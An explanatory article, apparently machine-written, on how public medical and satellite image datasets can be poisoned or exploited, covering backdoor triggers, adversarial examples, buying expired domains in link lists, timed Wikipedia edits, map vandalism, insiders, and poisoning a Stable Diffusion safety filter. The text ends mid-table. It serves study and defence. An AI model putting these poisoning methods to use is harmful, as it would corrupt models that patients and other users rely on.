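# Misuse of public image datasets in adversarial machine learning, and how provenance and access controls respond

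## Public image datasets and the ways they can be attacked

A public image dataset is a collection of images, usually with labels, that people outside the organisation that made it can obtain to train or test machine-learning models. For example, given enough chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no finding", a training program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Medical and satellite imaging both rely on shared collections because labelled images are expensive and few research groups can produce them in bulk. The survey *Project Imaging-X* (2026) covers more than 1,000 open-access medical image datasets from the past 25 years. In the early 2010s, medical image datasets often held tens or hundreds of images, few enough to check by eye, as Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues note in *Dataset Collections* (2026). Their own collection merges 1,034 public datasets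 into about 565,000 three-dimensional scans, too many to check that way.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models and defences against them. An attacker can alter images that other people will train on, or use public images to work out how to fool a model that someone else has already trained. Both attacks depend on how the images are created and distributed.

### From scanner and satellite to labelled image

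ChestX-ray14 comes from the Clinical Center, a research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, took frontal chest X-rays dating from 1992 to 2015 from the hospital's image archive and shrank them to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. To de-identify the images before release, which means removing anything that could lead back to a patient, the team deleted each file's header, which holds the patient's details, and two people reviewed every image, according to the trade magazine Chief Healthcare Executive. Ronald Summers, whose laboratory did the work, said in AuntMinnie's *NIH opens massive x-ray database to propel AI research* (2017) that the reviewers were looking for stray dates and personal information.

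Software labeled the images by searching the radiologists' written reports for disease names, and nobody went through the images again. The software ignored mentions that the report negated or hedged, so "clear of pneumothorax" would not count as a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The first version covered eight findings in 108,948 images. The expanded version, ChestX-ray14, covers fourteen findings in 112,120 images, 60,412 of which have none of the fourteen.

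Wang and colleagues tested the software on 900 reports that two annotators had read. Of the labels it assigned, 94.4% were correct, and it found 94.4% of the labels it should have found. If that rate held across the whole dataset, about 4,500 of its roughly 81,000 disease labels would be wrong. The software did worse on reports from another source, where fewer than half of its pneumonia labels were correct. Both tests compare the software with people reading the same reports, so neither measures whether a label fits the image. Google Cloud, which hosts a second copy of the dataset, now offers better labels for 4,374 of the images, about 4% of the total. Panels of three radiologists settled these labels after reviewing their disagreements. Errors on this scale matter for security because a handful of deliberately wrong labels would sit among thousands of accidental ones.

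Other medical datasets combine manual and automatic labelling. For PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, physicians labelled 27% of the reports and a trained model labelled the rest (Bustos, 2019).

Satellite datasets also start from an archive, but they have no patients to protect, and the raw images are often free to all. EuroSAT (Helber, Bischke and colleagues, 2017) is a standard dataset for land-use and land-cover classification, which labels a piece of ground by what people use it for or what physically covers it. The team downloaded scenes from Sentinel-2A, a satellite in the European Union's open Copernicus programme, choosing cities in 34 European countries and days with little cloud. They cut the scenes into 27,000 tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. At ten metres per pixel, each tile covers 640 by 640 metres of ground.

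Each tile records brightness in thirteen spectral bands, or ranges of wavelengths, from visible blue to short-wave infrared. The labels come from the European Urban Atlas, an existing land-use map, and sort the tiles into ten classes such as forest, river, highway and industrial buildings. Helber and colleagues then looked through all 27,000 tiles several times and removed those that were mislabelled or full of snow or ice, which is far more checking than most large datasets get. The checking is limited, though, because an ordinary colour picture shows only three of the thirteen bands and would not reveal a change confined to the other ten.

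### How datasets reach their users

The simplest way to release a dataset is to put the files on an official archive. NIH (2017) put the chest X-rays on the file-sharing service Box, free to researchers anywhere, and AuntMinnie reported about 100 downloads a day in the first week. Other copies soon appeared. Google's copy includes versions it converted to DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans. A listing on Academic Torrents, *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories*, also offers the image files.

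A link-list dataset consists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. This spares the publisher from storing or redistributing the images, but the publisher can't determine what later users receive, because whoever controls an address can change the image behind it.

Community platforms such as Kaggle and Hugging Face let account holders post datasets for others to download. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) describes how medical images, which used to be proprietary, have moved steadily onto these sites. A recent example is *AMPLIFAI* (2026), a 146-gigabyte set of liver CT scans assembled from public repositories and distributed through Hugging Face. *Copycats* also reports vague licences, duplicates and missing metadata on the platforms, along with a lack of persistent identifiers, the permanent reference numbers that let a user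 confirm which version of a dataset they have. These problems weaken provenance, the record of where data came from, how it was changed and who has held it. Provenance can also be weak in datasets that don't contain images. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a table of patient measurements that researchers still use to train stroke-prediction models, although its provenance cannot be confirmed, according to published notices on earlier work.

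Under controlled access, the publisher releases data only to approved users who accept its conditions. MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a chest X-ray dataset that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) presented in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, requires users to sign an agreement not to pass the images on. Open and controlled access overlap in practice. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025), a study of the datasets used in medical imaging contests, classed 81% of them as publicly available, yet 38% required registration and 20% required the organiser's approval.

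When several copies of a dataset are in circulation, users need a way to compare files. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any bit of the file changes, so users can confirm that a download is identical to the original. It cannot be used to match copies of an X-ray once someone has resized one or saved it in another format, as Google did. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that stays similar as long as the image looks similar. Kirchhoff and colleagues used perceptual hashes to find scans that appear in more than one dataset. Because slight edits may barely change a perceptual hash, a match does not prove that the pixels are unchanged.

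### Attacks on training data

The vocabulary for attacks on models comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides a model's life into two stages, training and deployment. Training sets the model's internal numbers from the data. In deployment, the finished model receives new images and produces answers, a step that most researchers call inference.

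Data poisoning attacks the first stage by deliberately altering training data so that models trained on it misbehave. The poisoner must control some of the images, their labels, or both, but needs no access to the hospital or company that later trains on them. The usual measure of that control is the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that are poisoned. A rate of 1% in ChestX-ray14 would mean about 1,120 images.

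Poisoning attacks differ in how much the attacker must know. Swapping labels requires no knowledge of the model, though it may take many swaps to reduce the model's overall accuracy. Subtler methods calculate which changes to which images will do the most harm, which requires either the details of the model or a stand-in for it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the images but their labels remain correct. Vassilev and colleagues consider this more realistic because the people who supply data often do not label it, but it typically takes more poisoned images to work.

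An attacker can poison a dataset to make a model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy tests will usually reveal, or to make it misclassify a few chosen images. The most common form in work on medical and satellite images is the backdoor, a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when an image contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger (NIST's term is "backdoor pattern"). Suppose an attacker adds a small bright square to the corner of some X-rays that show a collapsed lung, and relabels those X-rays "no finding". A model trained on the result may read ordinary X-rays as well as any other model, and so pass its tests, but it reports no finding when an X-ray has the square in the corner. In a land-cover dataset, the same method could teach a model to label an industrial site as pasture whenever the tile contains a particular patch of colour.

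A backdoor attack requires the attacker to plant altered images in the training data and later get the trigger into an image that the finished model processes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no other attack in the literature requires control at both stages. With a chest X-ray, the attacker would have to alter the scan between the machine and the software that analyzes it, unless the trigger can be placed in front of the scanner.

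### Attacks on finished models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model misreads it. The training data can be perfectly clean. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a review of attacks on satellite-image models, give the standard definition. Let *f* be a model that assigns the correct label *y* to an image *x*. The attacker looks for a change *δ* to the pixel values such that

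*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the change and *ε* is a limit small enough that a person sees no difference. The usual way to find *δ* borrows the machinery of training. Training uses a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and adjusts the model to push that number down. The attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. In one of the review's illustrations, a change of this sort makes a model label a picture of an aeroplane "runway" with high confidence.

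The attacker here must control the image that the model receives. The attack's other requirements depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can directly compute how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. Recent methods can find an adversarial example this way with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but a hospital's private system may not accept queries from outsiders. Gray-box attacks lie in between; for example, the attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters.

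Public datasets matter most when the attacker cannot inspect the target model. The attacker trains a stand-in, called a surrogate model, on public data and uses white-box knowledge of it to build adversarial examples. Some of these examples will also fool the target. This is called transfer, and it happens because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. Some tests count any wrong answer as a success, while stricter ones require an answer the attacker chose beforehand, so success rates are comparable only when they use the same criterion.

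### Dual use

"Dual use" usually describes goods with both civilian and military applications. For image datasets, it means that the images researchers use to build and test models also show attackers what those models learn from. EuroSAT's documentation gives the ten classes, the tile size and the wavelength of every band, and its images show what a typical example of each class looks like. A student training a first land-cover model and an attacker building a surrogate model both need this information.

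MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, lists this use in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The *Datasets* entry covers collecting public data that a victim uses or that resembles the victim's data. The second case matters more in medicine. A hospital may train its model on private scans, but chest X-rays look much alike across hospitals, so an attacker with ChestX-ray14 has a fair idea of what the private set contains. A separate entry, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, covers releasing a poisoned dataset, either a new one or an altered version of an existing open one. Both entries describe what attackers may do but give no figures for how often it has happened.

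The older concern was more about trust than information. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared shared datasets, models and code to a public well. Developers use these resources because they save a great deal of time and money, but most have no practical way to check them. Since many models are trained on the same dataset, a single successful alteration can reach all of them.

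Open access also helps defenders. Radiologists were able to correct labels in ChestX-ray14 because the images were available, and Kirchhoff and colleagues could trace duplicated scans because other groups had published theirs. Closing a dataset would also not always keep similar images from an attacker. Anyone can download Sentinel-2 scenes and cut new tiles from them, so withdrawing EuroSAT would deprive an attacker of little more than the labels. Outsiders have no such source of new chest X-rays, so limiting access to X-ray datasets could make more difference, at least for those not already in circulation.

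## How altered images enter a public dataset

Most research on data poisoning assumes the altered images are already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could put them there. The attacker has to become, or take over from, someone who holds the images between their collection and someone else's training run. For a dataset distributed as a list of links, the holders are the owners of many different websites. For a hospital's files they are the hospital's staff, and on a community platform they are the people who opened the accounts.

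### Buying addresses in a link list

When a dataset is a list of web addresses, its publisher does not control the images that users download from them. An attacker can change the image at an address after the publisher has seen it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and a later user see different images at the same address. Users are exposed if they assume the image is unchanged.

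An attacker can change a website's pictures more easily by taking over its expired domain name (the "example.com" part of an address) than by breaking into the site. Website owners lease their domain names, and when an owner stops paying to renew one, anyone can take over the name and every address under it. The new owner then chooses what image a visitor to the old addresses receives. The attacker needs no inside knowledge, since the dataset's published list of image addresses shows which names to look for. The attacker can't change the captions or the list, but can pick domains whose images have captions that suit the attack.

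To find out how much of this was possible, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten link-list datasets from two data centres, in May and August 2022. They counted a name as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired names a registrar was selling, left out those that resellers already held, and worked out how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the names that cost least per image. Their results for eight of the datasets are below. The first three hold photographs of faces, and the rest pair web images with captions.

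| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
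| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

LAION-400M, from the non-profit LAION, had about 2.9 million images on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of roughly 200,000 of them. As little as $60 would have been enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this amount, at July 2023 prices, would buy a year's control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images.

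Older lists of image links are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new lists are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the links, long enough for some of the earliest links' domains to expire.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes owners, so its impact depends on how many still do. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. They answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received an altered image.

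To exclude web crawlers and other visitors, the team counted a download only when a single internet address fetched at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, requested images from all six domains, and made at least half of its requests for that dataset. By this count, LAION-400M had at least ten downloads a month and CC-3M at least 29. Over six months, more than 800 downloads across all the datasets could have included poisoned images. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out anyone who spread a download over several addresses or took only part of a dataset.

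### Testing whether a few replaced images are enough

An attacker's control over some of a dataset's images matters only if those images change what a model learns. Earlier poisoning experiments on image-caption models used about three million images and let the attacker rewrite the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning on a dataset more than a hundred times as large, without changing the captions.

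The researchers trained a CLIP-type model, which learns to match pictures with captions and classifies a new picture by choosing the class name that matches it most closely. For each of ten classes, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions in LAION-400M that contained the word and whose images were on domains that could be bought cheaply. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images for each class with one unrelated picture. After training, the model assigned 60% of these substituted pictures to the attacker's chosen class.

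The second test targeted the safety filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter uses a CLIP-type model to spot sexual content. The team paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION's records marked as unsafe. The attack made the filter flag the harmless pictures with a success rate of over 90%.

A thousand images is 0.00025% of LAION-400M, far below the 0.01% that $60 would buy. But one model was trained on all twenty attacks at once, so its training data contained up to 20,000 replaced images, or about 0.005% of the total. Each success rate also comes from only ten pictures. The model learned to misread particular pictures that the attacker had chosen in advance, which is a narrower result than a backdoor that would work on any image containing the trigger.

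Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now come with cryptographic hashes of the image files: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger list. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool which made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The check is still optional, partly because it also rejects images that a website has merely resized. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

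The paper's reviewers at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection was missing for every large dataset of the previous decade. Both points are fair, because the remedy was well known but hardly anyone used it. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the popular scripts for downloading these datasets ignored them.

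### Link lists in 2025 and 2026

LAION later withdrew LAION-5B, the most prominent link list, over links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in 2024. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION removed 2,236 links by comparing the list with hashes of known illegal images and web addresses, which left about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. That comparison would not reveal whether a domain had changed owners.

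A large portion of the linked images has disappeared since the original release, so *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had to check with each server that an image still existed when collecting 10,000 image-text pairs from the cleaned list. This check shows only that something is at the address, not that it is the original image.

In the best recent count, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, tried 371.8 million links from DataComp, another large link list, up to April 2026. They retrieved a file from 76.1% of the links, and another 6.4% returned a "not found" error. For 2.9%, or 10.9 million links, the domain name did not work. That is about twice the highest share Carlini and colleagues found in any list of captioned images, but the two figures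 are not strictly comparable because Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups over three months, while a crawler can also record a failure when a working domain is briefly unreachable. The 2.9% figure also does not show how many of the domain names were for sale.

The caption of a dead link also stays in the dataset, which helps an attacker choose targets. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of DataComp's main image pool, searched the captions of images that failed to download for personal information such as passports and driving licences. An attacker could search the same way for "satellite image" or "chest X-ray" to find which domains to buy.

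Researchers still publish and use datasets that link to images instead of including them. Oh and colleagues released new captions for about 490 million images without the images. Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident photographs, is still available only as labels attached to web addresses, as *Theia* (2026) explains. The *Theia* team wrote a downloader to collect 100,000 of the dataset's pictures. It discards incomplete files and error pages sent in place of images, and tries another link when a download fails permanently. These checks would not catch a deliberately substituted image, because it would be a complete and valid file.

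Publishers can avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), a dataset of about 12 million images free of copyright, does this because other people can change what open-web links lead to. Few publishers of web images can do the same, since copyright and storage costs are the main reasons for publishing links instead of images.

Split-view poisoning does not apply to ChestX-ray14 and EuroSAT, described in the previous section, because they come as files. It is more relevant to the newer satellite datasets that pair images with text, because several of them began as selections from a list of links. *From LAION-5B to LAION-EO* (2023) describes a set of satellite images selected from LAION-5B. For *SkyScript* (2023), researchers trained a classifier to recognise remote-sensing images and used it to select 726,000 image-text pairs from LAION's English list. The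 classifier was 99.96% accurate on test images, but a filter like this is applied to each picture only once, so an entry stays in the selection even if the picture at its address later changes.

RS5M, a dataset of five million remote-sensing images, draws part of its material from eleven public image-text datasets. According to *A Survey on Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), RS5M's makers searched those datasets for remote-sensing keywords and then used a model to remove duplicates and improve quality. If an attacker replaces an image in one of those datasets, the replacement keeps the original caption and so still matches the search. The quality check might remove a picture of a cat, but probably not a real satellite image that doesn't match its caption.

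It is hard to establish how much this matters for today's largest image models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a current model used LAION's lists.

### Editing a website just before a snapshot

Some datasets are snapshots of an entire website, taken at set times. To alter one, an attacker needs to control a page only at the moment of the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and studied it on Wikipedia, where anyone can edit and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. People who train on a snapshot assume that the volunteers have already cleaned it.

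English Wikipedia makes snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia reports its progress live. An attacker can therefore estimate when an article will be copied from how long after the start it was copied last time. In most cases, this method predicted the time to within about half an hour. Since roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour, many well-timed edits would last long enough to enter the snapshot, and they would stay there after volunteers had repaired the live page.

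Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they examined. They made no edits themselves. Their estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive accounts, so a real attacker would achieve less. The attack mostly threatens text models, but it can also reach image datasets because some link lists include pictures from Wikipedia articles.

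### Tampering with volunteer-made maps

Satellite datasets have a related weakness when their labels come from a map that anyone can edit. An attacker changes the labels by editing the map, without altering the satellite images. Dataset builders trust that any errors left on the map are accidental and that other volunteers have corrected the rest.

EuroSAT took its labels from an official European map, but other datasets rely on volunteers. *LHRS-Bot* (2024), which introduces a model that answers questions about satellite images, paired images from around the world with tags from a volunteer-made map database and used a language model to turn the tags into captions. A false tag would therefore end up in the caption. Researchers also train models to find buildings using outlines from OpenStreetMap, the largest of these volunteer-made maps. *OpenStreetMap* (2020), a review of the map's use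 in machine learning, notes that people have deliberately drawn some of these outlines wrong. It describes methods for finding them, including one that looks for unusual building shapes.

Tampering with the map itself is well documented:

- In 2012 Google dismissed two contractors who had entered false data, including reversed one-way streets. In 2018 someone gave places around New York City antisemitic names. Both cases appear in a blog post, *vandalism of openstreetmap* (2026), which summarises Wikipedia's account of them.
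- On the OpenStreetMap forum, the thread *Vandalism and blocks in Israel* lists accounts that defaced the map there. Other volunteers were still working out which of the changes they had undone.
- In 2026 OpenStreetMap temporarily stopped accepting new accounts from Tor, a network that hides users' locations, after sustained abuse by a malicious actor, according to the community newsletter weeklyOSM.

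Vandalism was one reason OpenStreetMap limited how quickly users can make edits. *What happens when VGI is threatened*, by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this change (VGI stands for volunteered geographic information).

The New York case is the closest example of how errors could enter a dataset. Volunteers quickly restored the correct names on OpenStreetMap, but the false ones still appeared in applications that received their map data through the company Mapbox. A satellite dataset built from the map before the names were restored would also have kept the error. It is unknown whether this has ever happened, since the recorded cases involve maps and the applications that display them. Most of those cases were also easy to notice. A poisoner would make subtler changes, such as marking some industrial sites as farmland, which volunteers would have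 less reason to check.

*Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022) describes a model trained to recognise vandalism, using edits that other volunteers had reversed as examples. Because someone had noticed the vandalism in every example, the model may do worse on subtle changes.

### Uploading a poisoned dataset

An attacker can publish a dataset on a community platform, presenting it as new or as a convenient copy of a well-known one. This gives more control than buying domains, because the uploader provides the images, labels and description. Users have to trust that the contents match the description and that the uploader is who they appear to be. Both are hard to check without the metadata and version records that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found missing on Kaggle and Hugging Face.

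Someone who uploads an altered dataset has little control over who uses it. Expired domains already have an audience because people are downloading the image lists that point to them, while a new upload has to attract users. A small specialist dataset may attract them easily if no other dataset covers the same disease or type of terrain.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats shared models and datasets as an established route for attackers. The report attributes several recent poisoning incidents on public model repositories to contractors and groups aligned with states, but it does not name the incidents, and the works it cites for them are mainly academic papers about how such attacks could work. Its one named example, PoisonGPT, is a tampered language model. The evidence that anyone has posted a poisoned image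 dataset to harm its users is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it could be done.

### Insiders and contributing hospitals

The official release of a medical dataset can also contain altered images if someone changed them before publication. ChestX-ray14 came from a working hospital's archive. Two people looked at every image before its release, but they were checking for personal information. If an employee had altered scans in the archive beforehand, the hospital would have released them under its own name. Hashes would not have revealed the changes, because the publisher would have calculated them from the altered files.

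Abtahi and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, examine insider attacks in detail. They reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and constructed eight hypothetical attack scenarios from them, which they state are "not documented incidents". The typical attacker is a radiology technician, data analyst or research coordinator who handles data as part of the job but has no access to the model's code or the computers that train it.

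In one scenario, a hospital regularly retrains a pneumonia model on scans from its own image archive. An insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a training set of a million, and the retrained model misses pneumonia in patients from one demographic group. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the hospital would take six to twelve months to notice, partly because the errors would resemble the unequal care some groups already receive.

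In a second scenario, the attack targets a company that trains a general medical imaging model and licenses it to hospitals. An attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples to the company's training data. Each hospital then adjusts the model to its own patients, but the backdoor survives, and between 50 and 200 institutions end up with it. Most of the other scenarios, which range from operating-room schedules to organ transplants, do not involve images.

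Datasets that combine data from several hospitals are also exposed to insiders at those hospitals. The organisers depend on each hospital to check what it sends, and privacy rules may keep them from examining the records closely themselves. In an example from Abtahi and colleagues, one of 50 hospitals includes 250 poisoned samples among the 20,000 it contributes. The poisoned samples make up 1.25% of that hospital's data but only 0.025% of the whole dataset, so they are easiest to find before the data leaves the hospital.

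The scenarios are plausible about access, since many people handle hospital images, but their numbers need more caution. Abtahi and colleagues ran no attacks themselves, and their estimates of detection time are expert judgement. They report success rates of 70% to 95% with 100 to 500 poisoned images for the type of image model most common in radiology, but those figures come from laboratory benchmarks made up largely of everyday photographs, with some medical images. They also argue that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the data, so a larger dataset offers no protection. The newest study they cite for this was on language models, so the claim is less certain for X-rays.

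Hershkovitz also distinguishes two kinds of insider. An employee with a grievance tends to do obvious damage, whereas someone recruited by a foreign state or a competitor is more likely to plant a subtle change and leave it in place for years. Routine quality checks have a reasonable chance of catching the obvious damage but will probably miss the subtle change.

### The search for real attacks

There is no well-documented case of someone maliciously poisoning a public image dataset outside research. Carlini and colleagues looked for one. An attacker who had bought a domain to poison a dataset would leave two signs, a new owner for the domain and images that differ from the originals.

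The original CC-3M images were available for comparison. Among the domains with more than ten images, only one showed both signs. A domain reseller had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. This was not an attack, but it worked the same way, since anyone downloading CC-3M at that time could have received the advertisement under the old image's caption. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more domains, but their owners had only let the registration lapse for a while and saved the images in a new format.

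LAION-400M was harder to search because the researchers had only numerical summaries of the original images. By August 2022, about 183 million images no longer closely matched their summaries. The researchers examined a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed images, including the 700 with the most, and found nothing malicious. A large attack before late 2022 is therefore unlikely, but they could have missed a small one, since 1,000 images were enough in their own test. The search also covered only purchased domains, so it does not rule out tampering by insiders or through uploads.

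Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases of data poisoning, but none is an attack on an image dataset. Two involve text: Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages within 16 hours of its launch in 2016, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, planted more than 1,900 links in Wikipedia articles. The other two are research demonstrations, the work by Carlini and colleagues and a 2018 study in which researchers corrupted a model for setting doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

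The closest known examples of image data poisoning in practice come from artists. After the release of Stable Diffusion, users of the portfolio site ArtStation uploaded images containing the words "NoAI" to protest the use of their work for training. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes this as an attempt to taint the data of future image generators, and treats it as a sign that targeted poisoning is no longer only an academic idea. Some artists have since turned to Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures so that text-to-image models trained on them respond incorrectly to particular prompts. These artists change their own work to discourage others from taking it, often openly. An attacker who wanted a hospital's model to fail would have good reason to hide, so the lack of known attacks of this kind is only weak evidence that none have happened.

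## How copies and merged collections spread faulty images

An altered image can do harm outside the dataset it started in. People who download a public dataset often crop or relabel the images, re-upload them under another name, or merge them with other datasets to train a larger model. The original publisher has no control over these versions and often doesn't know they exist. So far researchers have measured only ordinary reuse, with no attacker involved. A poisoned image would probably spread the same way, because few people check every image when they copy a dataset.

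### Duplicate scans in merged medical collections

A dataset collection is a large training set made by merging existing datasets. Collections of three-dimensional medical scans grew from about 1,000 scans in 2020 to about 300,000 in 2025, according to Kirchhoff and colleagues. Of the twelve earlier collections they list, two use filenames to record where scans came from, and the other ten give only limited information.

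To find out how much public datasets overlap, the team searched its collection of 564,885 scans for duplicates. The collection includes 1,034 datasets, 782 of them from OpenNeuro, an archive of brain-imaging studies. The team counted OpenNeuro as a single dataset, which left 253 to compare.

The team compared the scans by perceptual hash. Their program shrinks each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells and finds the median brightness. It then records whether each cell is above or below that median, which gives a 4,096-bit hash. Two scans count as duplicates if their hashes differ in at most 100 bits, or about 2.4%. Because the program compares each cell with the scan's own median, making the whole scan brighter does not change the hash. Checking every scan against every other would take about 160 billion comparisons, so an index first picks out the most likely matches.

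This search found 56,051 duplicate pairs, and in 44,727 of them the two hashes were identical. The team found another 62,436 pairs by adapting the method to particular datasets and tracing overlaps by hand, for a total of 118,487. The standard search alone found fewer than half of the known duplicates.

Counting pairs overstates the number of repeated scans, since four copies of one scan make six pairs. In all, 64,888 scans had at least one duplicate. Removing the extra copies cut the collection by 40,635 scans, or 7.2%. These figures imply that about 24,000 distinct scans appeared an average of 2.7 times each.

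Of the 253 datasets, 136 shared scans with another dataset. The largest cluster connected 107 datasets, including several popular sets of abdominal scans. A single shared scan is enough to link two datasets, so some datasets in the cluster may be linked only through others and have no scans in common.

The team also checked 5,000 pairs by hand. Of the 1,000 pairs that the program had flagged as duplicates, 989 were real, a precision of 0.99. Of the 4,000 pairs that it had not flagged, 974 were duplicates. Many of these were different reconstructions of the same scan, or images from different phases of one examination. Each unflagged pair consisted of a scan and its closest match, and the team chose the pairs to cover a range of distances, so the 974 misses don't show what share of all duplicates the program overlooks. The figure of 118,487 is still a minimum, because the program missed these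 duplicates and can also miss scans that have been rotated, flipped or cropped.

The hash is even worse at detecting small deliberate changes. A typical CT slice is 512 pixels wide, so each cell of the grid is about 32 pixels wide. A trigger of a few pixels would hardly change the hash, and the program would probably treat the altered scan and its clean original as duplicates. Someone removing duplicates could then delete the clean scan and keep the altered one.

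### Following one set of liver scans

LiTS is a public set of CT scans with outlines of the liver and its tumours. Kirchhoff and colleagues traced it through several later datasets:

- The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a group of ten datasets for testing models on different organs, includes an overlapping set of liver scans under another name.
- AbdomenCT-1K (2020) merges the liver scans with datasets of the kidney, pancreas and spleen.
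- CT-ORG, a dataset for outlining several organs, also contains LiTS.
- AbdomenAtlas 1.1 (2024) includes both AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, so the liver scans can enter it twice.
- CADS (2025), which merges 42 datasets into about 22,000 scans, includes AbdomenCT-1K.

If an insider had altered ten scans before LiTS was first released, all five later datasets could contain them, and correcting LiTS would not correct the others. If an attacker altered the scans in AbdomenCT-1K instead, LiTS and CT-ORG would stay clean, but AbdomenAtlas 1.1 could include both a clean and an altered copy of the same scan. Anyone who noticed the mismatch would still have to work out which copy was the original.

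The makers of a collection may replace the images' original labels, which would remove a false label but leave altered pixels in place. Some use a trained model to produce the new labels, and Kirchhoff and colleagues warn that this can pass on biases from the model's training data. A model trained on poisoned scans could pass on its errors in the same way.

Overlap also makes faulty data harder to notice during testing. For example, FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both contain AutoPET, a set of whole-body scans. A developer who trains a model on one and tests it on the other is partly testing it on its training scans. If some of those scans have the same false labels in both datasets, the test will count the model's mistakes as correct.

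Merging can also work against an attacker, because collections often resample or crop their scans, which might blur a small trigger or cut it off. Kirchhoff's team measured how far scans spread but did not test whether a backdoor would survive copying and merging.

### Copies on Kaggle and Hugging Face

On community platforms, a single dataset can have hundreds of copies. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues looked at skin-lesion images from the ISIC archive, which released several datasets for competitions between 2016 and 2020. In May 2024 they found 640 related datasets on Kaggle and 27 on Hugging Face. The originals take up 38 gigabytes and the Kaggle versions 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Some versions contain cropped images or extra annotations. Several popular ones, with around 13,000 downloads, did not name the original source or give a licence.

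In October 2024 the team searched Kaggle for copies of other well-known medical datasets. The table shows six of them.

| Dataset | Images | Copies on Kaggle | Size of original | Size of all copies | Copies with a licence | Copies with a description |
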